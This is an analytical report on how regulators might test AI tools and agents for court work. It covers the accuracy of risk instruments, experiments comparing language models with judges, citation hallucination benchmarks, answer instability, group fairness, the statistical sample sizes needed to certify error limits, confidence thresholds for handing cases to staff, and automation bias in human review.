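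A vendor's accuracy figure usually measures only how the tool performs on its own. If the tool will advise a judge, the regulator also needs to know how judges respond to its advice, which requires a different kind of test.

Most of the evidence on the validity of the tools themselves concerns instruments that estimate whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of these instruments. If 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that always predicts "won't reoffend" is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the defendants who do.

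Researchers therefore prefer the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the tool gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defendant who missed court than to a randomly chosen one who came. A tie counts as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw on covered six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another covered nine sentencing tools and found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. With smaller studies included, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, so in at least one study a tool performed worse than chance.

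These tools have predictive power, but a tool with an AUC of 0.70 still makes many mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court, and the scores of those who would miss it and those who would appear follow bell curves of the same width. If the court sets the cut-off so that the tool wrongly flags 30% of the people who would appear, it will catch about 59% of those who wouldn't. The tool then flags 240 people who would appear and 118 who wouldn't, so two-thirds of the people it flags would have appeared. A higher cut-off would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of those who wouldn't appear. Choosing a cut-off therefore requires a value judgment about how serious each kind of error is, which the AUC doesn't measure.

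The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC wouldn't change, but a judge would read "40%" when the true figure was 20%. Very few validation studies report calibration, which measures whether estimated risks match actual rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk will reoffend.

These figures come mostly from older statistical tools. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use before trial, combines nine factors, and its weights seem to be coefficients from a standard regression, rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. None of these instruments reads a case file or operates other programs, so their AUCs aren't estimates of what an AI agent would achieve. A regulator also shouldn't assume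 an agent would do better, because newer methods have only sometimes beaten older ones when the inputs are a few facts such as age and criminal record.

Studies comparing algorithms with human judges have had mixed results. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In their simulation, following an algorithm could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA made more errors than judges and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Both findings can be right because the tools were different, so a regulator cannot infer from one tool's results that another will outperform judges.

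### Language models as judges

Unlike risk tools, language models can attempt to decide a legal dispute from a written description. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The case came in four versions, which varied in whether the description made the defendant sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent.

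Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy didn't. Judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like a judge, with little success.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary problem that an earlier study had given to 61 federal judges. After a car accident, a court must choose whether to apply Kansas or Nebraska law. A Wyoming court follows a strict rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to mean the state where both parties lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was sympathetic,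 making eight versions.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech article on the study, gives the results:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The newest models did best, and courts can now buy even newer ones. But a perfect score on eight versions of one problem doesn't show that a model would do as well on other legal problems. The models' training data may also have included the original experiment, which had already been published. And 52% probably understates how well a real court would do, because lawyers for both sides would argue the point and a clerk would often research it.

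The design also has a flaw, which the original researchers acknowledge, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. Wyoming and South Dakota differ both in how strict their doctrine is and in which state's law it favours. A judge who thinks people should live under the law of their home state would follow the law more often in South Dakota than in Wyoming, whatever their view of rules and standards.

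### Whether strict rule-following is a merit

Posner doubts that these results make the models better judges. UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experienced judges sometimes depart from the letter of the law to avoid a bad result, and a model can't learn when to do so because it learns from published opinions, which give the official reasons but not always the real ones.

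That defence of the judges is stronger for the war crimes case than for the car accident. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges in the car accident experiment, so it is hard to describe their departures from the law as mercy. Some of them may have been using the discretion that South Dakota's standard allows. But a group that follows the law about half the time, with no visible reason for the difference, may just be making mistakes, and the judges' humanity does not help people who lose cases because of those mistakes.

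In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide justly, whereas humans balanced the two. Asking a model to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made it slightly more flexible, but it remained far more rigid than the humans.

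The models can follow the law or pursue justice, but they don't readily weigh one against the other. Strictness is useful when the law leaves no choice, as in calculating whether a creditor sued in time, but it is a defect when the law requires judgment, for instance by letting a court excuse a late reply for "good reason". A regulator should test these two kinds of question separately, because a model that calculates every deadline correctly could still refuse to excuse any tenant who missed one while in hospital.

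*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts the Posner and Saran papers with Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). Choi questions the models' reliability, which the car accident experiment hardly tests because its answers were fairly clear.

### Invented citations

Errors in legal research seem easier to count, because a cited case either exists or doesn't. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that has counted 2,203 cases in which AI hallucinations came before a court, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also cites an older test in which commercial research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Across eight generations of ChatGPT models, the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently.

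*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law from November, reports more encouraging results. The best models almost never invented a section of a statute, even when answering from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. Most failures came from smaller models that rarely or never used the tool. Legal training helped only a little. When answering from memory, GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations, compared with 11.1% for a version with extra legal training.

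The tracker and the benchmark don't contradict each other. The tracker counts incidents that somebody noticed, including those where people used weak tools or didn't search. Its total rises as more people use AI, so it isn't an error rate. The benchmark results suggest an easy precaution for courts, which is to choose a strong model and have the surrounding software run a search every time, not only when the model initiates one.

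Language models are still unreliable when they cite case law from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested how well 21 models could supply American precedents without access to a database. On the tasks that depended most on retrieval, 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time, meaning that they named specific authorities that were wrong or overlapped little with the right ones. Recalling which of many thousands of rulings supports a point is much harder than recalling a numbered section of a code.

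Whether a citation is counted as fabricated depends on the list of laws the tester checks it against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) compared two versions of one national registry, the second rebuilt ten weeks after the first. On identical text, the measured fabrication rate was 15–21% with the first version and 0.1–1.1% with the second, and the ranking of the four systems also changed. Most of the supposed fabrications must have been real laws missing from the first version. *NitiBench+* guards against this error by excluding citations whose existence can't be determined from its collection of statutes. A court that tests research software should do the same, and have a librarian check a sample of the supposed fabrications before attributing them to the software.

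Checking that a citation exists won't catch a real case cited for a claim it doesn't support. Software might catch these errors too, but it isn't yet good enough to do so alone. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. An agent running GPT-5 found 84.4% of them, with an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where recall (R) is the share of errors found and precision (P) is the share of alarms that are correct. If both figures describe the same set of results, P is about 0.41, so roughly six in ten alarms were false. A clerk would still have to look up every citation, flagged or not. Liu and colleagues add that agents do worse without access to commercial legal databases, which also disadvantages litigants who can't afford a subscription.

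### Drafting and simulated trials

A draft judgment is harder to score than a citation, and examinations for judges are the closest thing to a neutral test. *Magis-Bench* (2026) tests 23 models on 74 questions from eight recent Brazilian examinations for judicial posts. Some of the questions require a complete civil or criminal judgment. Examinations come with official marking schemes, and they let the regulator compare models with the people who passed and became judges. But they also give the candidate a tidy set of facts, so a good mark doesn't show that a model can find the facts in a messy file.

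An earlier study of this kind, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), tested models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time, and the human judges who marked the papers found "cardinal errors". Those models are at least a year old, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of errors models can make than of how often current models make them.

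Marking hundreds of judgments by hand is expensive, so researchers often use language models as graders. In the Polish study, another model's grades differed substantially from the human ones. In the European human rights study, the scores from three newer model graders agreed with one another far more than the human scores did (0.41 against 0.09), but correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. In the Thai bar study, the three models gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5 to the essay that the human examiners had scored 1, 7 and 8. Agreement between models doesn't show that their grades are accurate, because they could all miss the same errors. A regulator can use model grades to decide which drafts a person should read first, but it shouldn't treat them as the result of the evaluation.

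Some researchers have begun to test agents on whole trials. Chen et al. (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, used materials from 100 real Chinese civil cases. Agents played the courtroom roles, presented claims and defences, examined the evidence, debated and produced a judgment. The researchers withheld the real judgments from the agents and used them for scoring. *LegalWorld* (2026) extends this to appeals. It uses a model to score how closely the outcome of each claim matches the real ruling, whether the procedure ran in the right order and whether each agent stayed in its role. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) also lists SimuCourt, a set of 420 Chinese judgments in criminal, civil and administrative cases.

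Simulations come closest to testing an agent, because a mistake at the evidence stage can carry through to the judgment. But their scores are hard to use. An agent that matches the real judgment is counted as successful even if the judge was wrong. Language models play the parties, and they answer the question they are asked, whereas a frightened tenant may talk about the damp when the court wants to know about the rent. A high score can also hide a serious error, since an agent that matches the real outcome on nine claims out of ten could have missed the one that decides whether somebody keeps their home.

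### When the same case gets different answers

A system could have a good average score and still treat identical cases differently. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 legal disputes from real cases. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked exactly the same question again, even at temperature zero, the setting that should make the output as predictable as possible.

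Running the software ten times and taking the majority answer would hide this problem. If seven runs favour the builder and three the customer, the case is probably close, which the judge would want to know. An authorisation could require the agent to stop and hand the case over when its answers split like this.

Slightly rewording a question can affect a model's answer as much as repeating it. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using 138 scenarios and nine wordings of each question. Some wordings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", for example, or asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This is a demanding test, since one different answer counts as a failure, and most of the models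 were small or old. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 scenarios, about half. Newer models may well do better. A regulator can repeat the test on any product in an afternoon, using its own forms and the words that litigants use.

Testing one model for consistency also does not show whether other models would give the same advice. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models advised on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time, so each was nearly perfectly consistent. A court that changed supplier could therefore change its approach to contract law without any judge or legislator deciding to do so.

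The advocate's skill also affects how models decide cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. The study had four models write arguments for each side, then asked 20 set-ups of other and similar models to decide. It randomly assigned the advocates to sides, so each would win half the time if only the merits counted. The better advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to more than 90% of the time.

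A judge ought to respond to good arguments, so some effect is healthy, and human judges presumably favour better lawyers too. A low figure isn't always reassuring either. Suttle and Lillis warn that a model may seem hard to persuade because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and relies on something irrelevant, such as which side it read first. The high figures should still worry a court where a landlord has a lawyer and the tenant doesn't.

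Tenants without lawyers may get worse answers from AI agents. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that lay wording and popular misconceptions about the law could lead models to hallucinate more, and that the most likely failure is that a model accepts the user's mistaken premise and builds on it. This is plausible but still needs testing. A court could have a lawyer rewrite real letters from litigants without changing the facts, then compare how the agent handles each version.

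A regulator comparing a tool's performance across groups has to choose which measure should be equal. Suppose a tool predicts missed court dates for two groups of 1,000 people, of whom 300 in group A and 100 in group B would miss court. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who would miss court, and half of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 180 people correctly and 180 wrongly in group A, and 60 correctly and 60 wrongly in group B. The wrongly flagged people make up 26% of the 700 in group A who would attend court, and 7% of the 900 in group B. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who would attend court are almost four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

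No tool can remove this conflict when the groups' underlying rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that accuracy was generally comparable across racial groups in 11 studies of pretrial tools, though three studies found it lower for defendants of colour. The studies mostly tested whether an alarm was equally likely to be correct in each group, so they could easily have missed a gap in false alarm rates. A regulator should ask for both figures for each group.

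### Choosing what to compare the software with

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) gives an example in its footnotes, using data from Choi's study. The answers of three models differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, about as much as a typical person's answers did (21 to 23 points).

Suppose 1,000 tenants ask a court to make their landlords return a deposit. Software would decide 6% of the claims wrongly, and judges would decide 4% wrongly. The wait for a judge is two years, and 150 tenants give up, 100 of whom should have won.

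| Comparator | Wrong outcomes per 1,000 claims | The software's 60 wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal judge | 0 | 60 more |
| An average judge with no queue | 40 | 20 more |
| An average judge after a two-year wait | 34 wrong decisions and 100 good claims abandoned, so 134 | 74 fewer |

The software makes the same mistakes in every row, but it looks unacceptable in the first and like a large improvement in the last. A regulator should be careful with the last row, because almost any software does better than a court that has stopped working. Hiring another judge, or using software only for the paperwork, might clear the queue and bring the figure down to 40. The fair comparison is with the best alternative the court could realistically afford.

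The totals also don't show which tenants the errors harm. The judge's 40 errors might be spread across all sorts of tenants, while the software's 60 might all affect tenants who shared a flat and paid the deposit jointly. The regulator therefore needs to see the pattern of errors as well as their number.

Measuring how well AI performs a judicial task requires a human error rate for comparison, which a court may never have measured. The court can get one by giving the same files to staff and software and having the same people mark both sets of answers without knowing who produced them. The staff should work at their usual speed with their usual interruptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe experiments in which people predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm, probably because they learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback.

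## How many test cases are enough

Once a court knows how often its own staff make mistakes, it can set an error limit for the agent. Neither the AI Act nor the American guidance gives a figure. Suppose a court that issues 50,000 orders for payment a year chooses 1%. An agent at that limit would get 500 orders wrong each year. The regulator has to decide how many past files the agent must process, and how many mistakes it may make on them, before anyone can claim that its true error rate is below 1%.

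### A test with no errors

An agent that gets every test file right may still have an error rate above zero, because it may have been lucky. If its true error rate is p and the files are independent, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The regulator looks for the rate U at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − U)^n = 0.05 gives:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

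U is the 95% upper bound on the error rate when a system makes no errors in n test cases, and it is about 3 divided by n. For 25 cases U is about 11%, and for 299 it is 0.997%, just enough to support "below 1%". Supporting "below 0.1%" takes 2,995 error-free cases, and "below 0.01%" takes 29,956. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves the exact formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models.

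The 95% means that an agent with a true error rate of 1% or more would fail the 299-file test more than 95% of the time. An agent that passed doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of having an error rate below 1%, since that also depends on how many bad agents vendors submit.

Marking the answers takes the most time. Reid and colleagues point out that checking legal work requires a qualified practitioner, whereas a programmer can often check code automatically. If a clerk needs 20 minutes per file, 299 files take about 100 hours and 2,995 take about 1,000.

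### Allowing a few errors

A zero-error test rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance (0.995^299) of passing the 299-file test.

A longer test can allow some mistakes. If the agent makes k errors in n files, the upper bound U is the rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05

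C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i files out of n. The bound is called the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula. A spreadsheet can calculate it as BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k). For 2 errors in 500 files, the observed rate is 0.4% but the bound is 1.25%, so the agent fails.

The more familiar formula, the observed error rate plus or minus about two standard errors, doesn't work here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the formula's interval shrinks towards zero width as the observed rate approaches zero, so an agent with no errors in ten files would seem perfect.

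The table gives the smallest test that supports "below 1%" for each number of permitted errors, and the chance that a good agent passes it.

| Errors permitted | Files needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99% |

The tests in every row protect litigants equally well, because an agent with a true rate of 1% passes each one about 5% of the time. The extra files in the larger tests make a good agent less likely to fail, which benefits both the vendor and the court that would use it. The number of files needed rises steeply for agents close to the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) notes in its work on testing automated control systems. An agent with a true rate of 0.8% would need a test of roughly 14,000 files to have an 80%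 chance of passing. A vendor with such an agent would do better to improve it than to pay for the test.

The regulator should choose a row before the test starts. *CORE-RL* suggests adding cases only while a pass still looks feasible, which saves money. But a tester who recalculates the bound after every file and stops at the first pass gives a bad agent many chances to pass by luck. The test plan therefore has to include the rules for stopping early, and the calculation has to account for them.

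### Case types, groups and serious errors

An error bound applies only to the mix of cases tested. Suppose 25 of the 299 clean files come from debtors who wrote in without a lawyer. The court can claim an error rate below 1% for the whole mix, but only below about 11% for those debtors. To claim a rate below 1% for each of three types of debt, with and without a lawyer, it needs 299 clean files in each of the six groups, or 1,794 in total.

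Running six tests also gives the agent six chances to pass one by luck. If its true rate were 1% in every group, it would pass at least one test about 26% of the time. Lonkar points out that separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence in all of them at once, and suggests dividing the 5% among the tests, which raises the requirement to 477 clean files per group. A court needs this correction if it authorises the agent for each group separately. It doesn't need the correction if it authorises the agent only when all six tests succeed, because an agent that is bad in any one group must still pass that group's test.

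Errors also differ in seriousness, and an average can hide the worst ones. Suppose the agent fills in 1,000 orders for payment, each with ten entries, and gets five entries wrong, or 0.05%. If all five are the sum owed, 0.5% of debtors received a demand for the wrong amount, and the upper bound on the rate of that mistake is about 1.05%, over the limit. Lonkar therefore wants a separate limit for each kind of critical error, on the same principle as the minimum conditions for including a task.

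*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in simulated customer service. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but the researchers still left safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere couldn't hide a rare catastrophe.

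Testing may never be enough for the most serious errors. To show that an agent reveals a protected address in fewer than one judgment in 10,000, a court would need almost 30,000 judgments without such a disclosure, more than many family courts publish in a decade. For such rare harms, Kaur advises requiring another kind of evidence instead of larger tests.

### When one fault fills a whole batch

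The formulas assume that each file is an independent trial, but court files often aren't. A debt collector may submit thousands of claims on one template, and an agent that misreads the interest box on one will probably misread it on all of them.

Survey statisticians use the design effect to estimate how much clustering reduces the effective sample size. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of files in each batch and ρ measures how alike the results within a batch are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a test has 1,000 files, 25 from each of 40 creditors, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the test is equivalent to about 294 independent files. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1%, compared with 0.3% from the simple formula. If ρ were 1, the test would be equivalent to 40 files and the bound would be about 7%. Kaur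 warns that putting the reduced number into the exact formula is only an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the clustering directly.

The court can reduce the problem by sampling a few files from each of many creditors. It should also check whether errors cluster in live cases. If all 500 wrong orders a year came from one landlord's template, a single correction would prevent them.

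### Live cases that differ from test cases

Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 0.2% of typed replies and 8% of handwritten ones. If 5% of the replies in the test are handwritten, its error rate in the test is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 8%, or 0.59%. If a charity then starts helping tenants reply by hand and the handwritten share rises to 30%, the error rate in use becomes 2.54%, although the agent hasn't changed. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases in the test and the mix in use.

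Kaur shows that an error-free test on one mix of cases puts no upper limit on errors in another, unless some assumption links the two. In the worst case, an agent fails on the kind of case that was rare in the test and is common in court. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a test's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A court deciding whether to use an agent needs the second, which has a wider margin of error because the tester might have drawn different questions.

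Random sampling is the usual way to link test results to the real caseload. If the court draws its test files at random from last year's register, the result holds for cases like last year's. Leaving out awkward files breaks this link, even when there is a good reason. For example, a court that drops the files on which its markers disagreed makes the test easier than the real caseload, so it should report how many it dropped. Testing each case type separately also helps, because an agent with an error rate under 1% on typed replies and under 1% on handwritten ones will stay under 1% however the proportions change. Separate tests don't cover types of case that didn't exist when the court ran them, such as claims under a new statute.

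### Second tries

A vendor that fails the test may want to retake it. An agent at the 1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-file test by luck, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh files. The regulator should therefore count every attempt, including any the vendor ran privately on the court's files, and tighten the test accordingly.

Running the agent on the same files again does not add test cases. If it processes 30 files ten times each, the court has 300 results but only 30 cases, and a record with no errors supports an upper bound of about 9.5% on the error rate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI framework for deciding when a business can deploy an agent, counts repeated runs of one case as one case.

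Running each test case several times helps measure consistency, provided that every result is reported. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent completed about 78% of computer tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. A litigant's case goes through the agent once, so the court needs the success rate on a single run, which neither figure gives. A vendor who quotes only the first figure hides most of the failures. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents often failed to repeat a success, and that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of large gains in accuracy.

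A pass also doesn't show that a model is reliable if the model has already seen the answers. This can happen because courts publish many judgments and developers train models on public text. NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A court can do the same by testing on unpublished files. Chatrath and colleagues add that anyone who adjusts a system after seeing its test results needs new cases for the next test.

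### Errors over twenty steps

The earlier calculation for a chain of four steps also works for longer runs. If each step is 99% reliable and the steps are independent, a 20-step run is fully right about 82% of the time (0.99^20). *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* uses a bound that doesn't require independence, which is that the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. For twenty steps with a 1% chance of failure each, that sum is 20%, so at least 80% of runs are right. If all the failures fall in the same runs, 99% of runs are right.

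For a 20-step run to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about 0.05% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. Showing that takes nearly 6,000 trials without a failure per step, or about 119,000 in total. Testing complete runs takes far fewer trials, because 299 runs without a failure support the same claim directly and also account for errors that steps cause in one another. Testing single steps is still useful for finding where a failed run went wrong.

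Single-step results can also mislead because testers usually start each step from a clean, prepared file. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem of how sure a developer can be that an agent *cannot* finish a dangerous task after it has failed every trial of every step. With four steps and ten failed trials of each, the developer can support a 1% ceiling on the chance that the agent finishes within 169 attempts, if each failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the same trials support that ceiling for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in live use than from the prepared starting points, which the trials can't check. A court that tests a drafting step on summaries written by clerks makes a similar assumption, because in live use the step will work from the agent's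 own summaries.

### Handing cases over to meet the limit

An agent whose error rate across all cases exceeds the limit may still meet the limit on those that are easy for it. The court sets a confidence threshold, and the agent hands any case below it to staff. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate on the cases the agent keeps but gives staff more work. A risk-coverage curve plots that error rate against the share of cases the agent keeps. The table shows four points on an invented curve for 10,000 cases, assuming that staff make errors in 2% of the cases they receive.

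| Share the agent keeps | Error rate on kept cases | Agent's errors | Staff errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 96 | 40 | 136 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| 40% | 0.4% | 16 | 120 | 136 |

At 60% the agent meets a 1% limit on its own cases, but the whole system still gets 1.1% wrong. Handing over more cases raises the total error rate, because the agent handles the next group better than staff would. The regulator therefore has to state whether the limit applies to the agent or to the whole system. The system's error rate is c × r + (1 − c) × h, where c is the share of cases the agent keeps, r is its error rate on them and h is the staff's error rate on the rest. This formula does not account for staff catching the agent's errors. Chatrath and colleagues warn that h may change with the threshold, since the cases an agent hands over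 tend to be harder.

Two agents with the same accuracy can have different curves. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone's kidneys had failed after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a human reviewer, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. The difference depends on how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that on one of their two benchmarks this ability hadn't noticeably improved, and had declined in some of the newest models.

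A court could use agreement among several models instead of one model's confidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models answered a set of mathematics problems with 95.6% accuracy overall. All four agreed on 85% of the problems, and on those they were right 99.5% of the time. But on a set of hard science questions, the unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, because the models made the same mistakes. Legal questions may well be more like the science questions, and a court should find out before relying on unanimity.

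The closest legal evidence comes from *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* by Saka (2026), who works at a legal AI company. Saka's system used the facts of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases to predict whether the court had found a violation. A tuned version kept 14% of the cases and was right on 96.8% of them, so its uncaught errors were about 0.5% of all 1,000 cases. An untuned version kept 29% and was right on 85.9%. The court had found a violation in almost 90% of the cases, so always predicting a violation would have been more accurate than the untuned version. Saka couldn't certify the tuned system for cases without a violation because the sample had too few of them.

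The court should choose the threshold on one set of files and test it on another. Only the cases the agent keeps in the second set count towards the 299, so an agent that keeps 14% of its cases needs to be tested on about 2,136 files.

Lonkar gives a rule for setting the threshold. Let q be the chance that the agent is right, h the reviewer's error rate, C the resources a review takes and L the loss from an error, in the same units as C. Review is worthwhile when q < 1 − h − C/L. If a review takes 15 minutes, reviewers err 1% of the time and the court treats a wrong order as equivalent to ten hours of lost work, the agent should hand over any case in which it is less than 96.5% sure. If somebody's home is at stake and the court puts the loss at a hundred hours, the threshold rises to 98.75%. If that sends staff more cases than they can review, lowering the threshold would shorten the queue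 but let through errors that reviewers would have caught.

Hand-over can also move errors and delays from one group to another, as Saka warns. Suppose an agent keeps 9,000 cases from people with lawyers and gets 0.5% wrong, and keeps 1,000 from people without lawyers and gets 5.5% wrong. The overall error rate is 1%, but 55 of the 100 errors affect people without lawyers, who have only a tenth of the cases. Handing over more of one group's cases can also harm that group. If an agent hands over half the letters written in poor English and a tenth of the rest, it may make very few mistakes, but the people who write poor English wait months longer for a human. The court should draw the curve separately for each group and compare the errors and the shares handed over.

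### Who chooses the limit

None of these formulas justifies setting the limit at 1%. Chatrath and colleagues' method can qualify an agent at 76% as readily as at 99%, and few people would accept a court whose orders were wrong a quarter of the time. The 95% is a convention too. Kaur replaces it with the regulator's judgment of how much worse it is to let in a bad agent than to delay a good one. If the regulator thinks it is 100 times worse, and has no prior view of whether the agent is good or bad, the test result must be 100 times more likely from a good agent than from a bad one. With good defined as a 0.5% error rate and bad as 1%, that takes 915 cases without an error. If the regulator thinks it is only ten times worse, 458 are enough.

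The ratio depends on whom the regulator asks. A court administrator with a two-year backlog sees the harm from delay every day. A debtor who receives a wrong order sees only the error, which rarely harms the creditors who benefit from speed. Using the staff's own error rate as the limit avoids some of this disagreement, but it accepts the errors staff now make, and comparisons need more data. Kaur calculates that a test with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 cases in each group.

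The limits should be set by whoever answers to the public for the courts, either the legislature or a judicial council that publishes its reasons and hears from the people the errors will affect. Testers and vendors can explain what each limit would require, but they shouldn't make the choice. Lonkar's requirement that the limits be fixed before anyone examines the results is the simplest protection against choosing a limit because the agent happened to meet it.

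## Whether human review makes a task safe

An agent that gets 3% of payment orders wrong can still meet a 1% limit if a clerk checks every order and corrects two out of three errors. Many rules rely on this kind of review. English judges must review and approve every AI output, and American court guidance calls for a person to check anything above minimal risk. People who write such rules assume that the reviewer will notice the errors. A few researchers have tested that assumption, and recent American court files show what happens when nobody checks the output.

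### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A clerk who has approved two hundred correct payment orders has little reason to open the contract behind the next one. Workload affects how people respond to automated aids, according to research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. The backlog that leads a court to buy software can therefore also weaken the human review that makes using it acceptable.

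Anchoring is harder to guard against, because it affects careful reviewers too. The first figure or answer a person sees pulls their own judgment towards it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges and jurors showed this effect, including one on how irrelevant numbers influence the sentences that legal experts propose. Suppose a draft judgment awards €12,000 for a broken ankle. The judge checks the medical report, finds every fact correct, thinks the sum a little high and awards €10,000. Without the draft, the same judge might have awarded €6,000, but checking the facts wouldn't reveal that.

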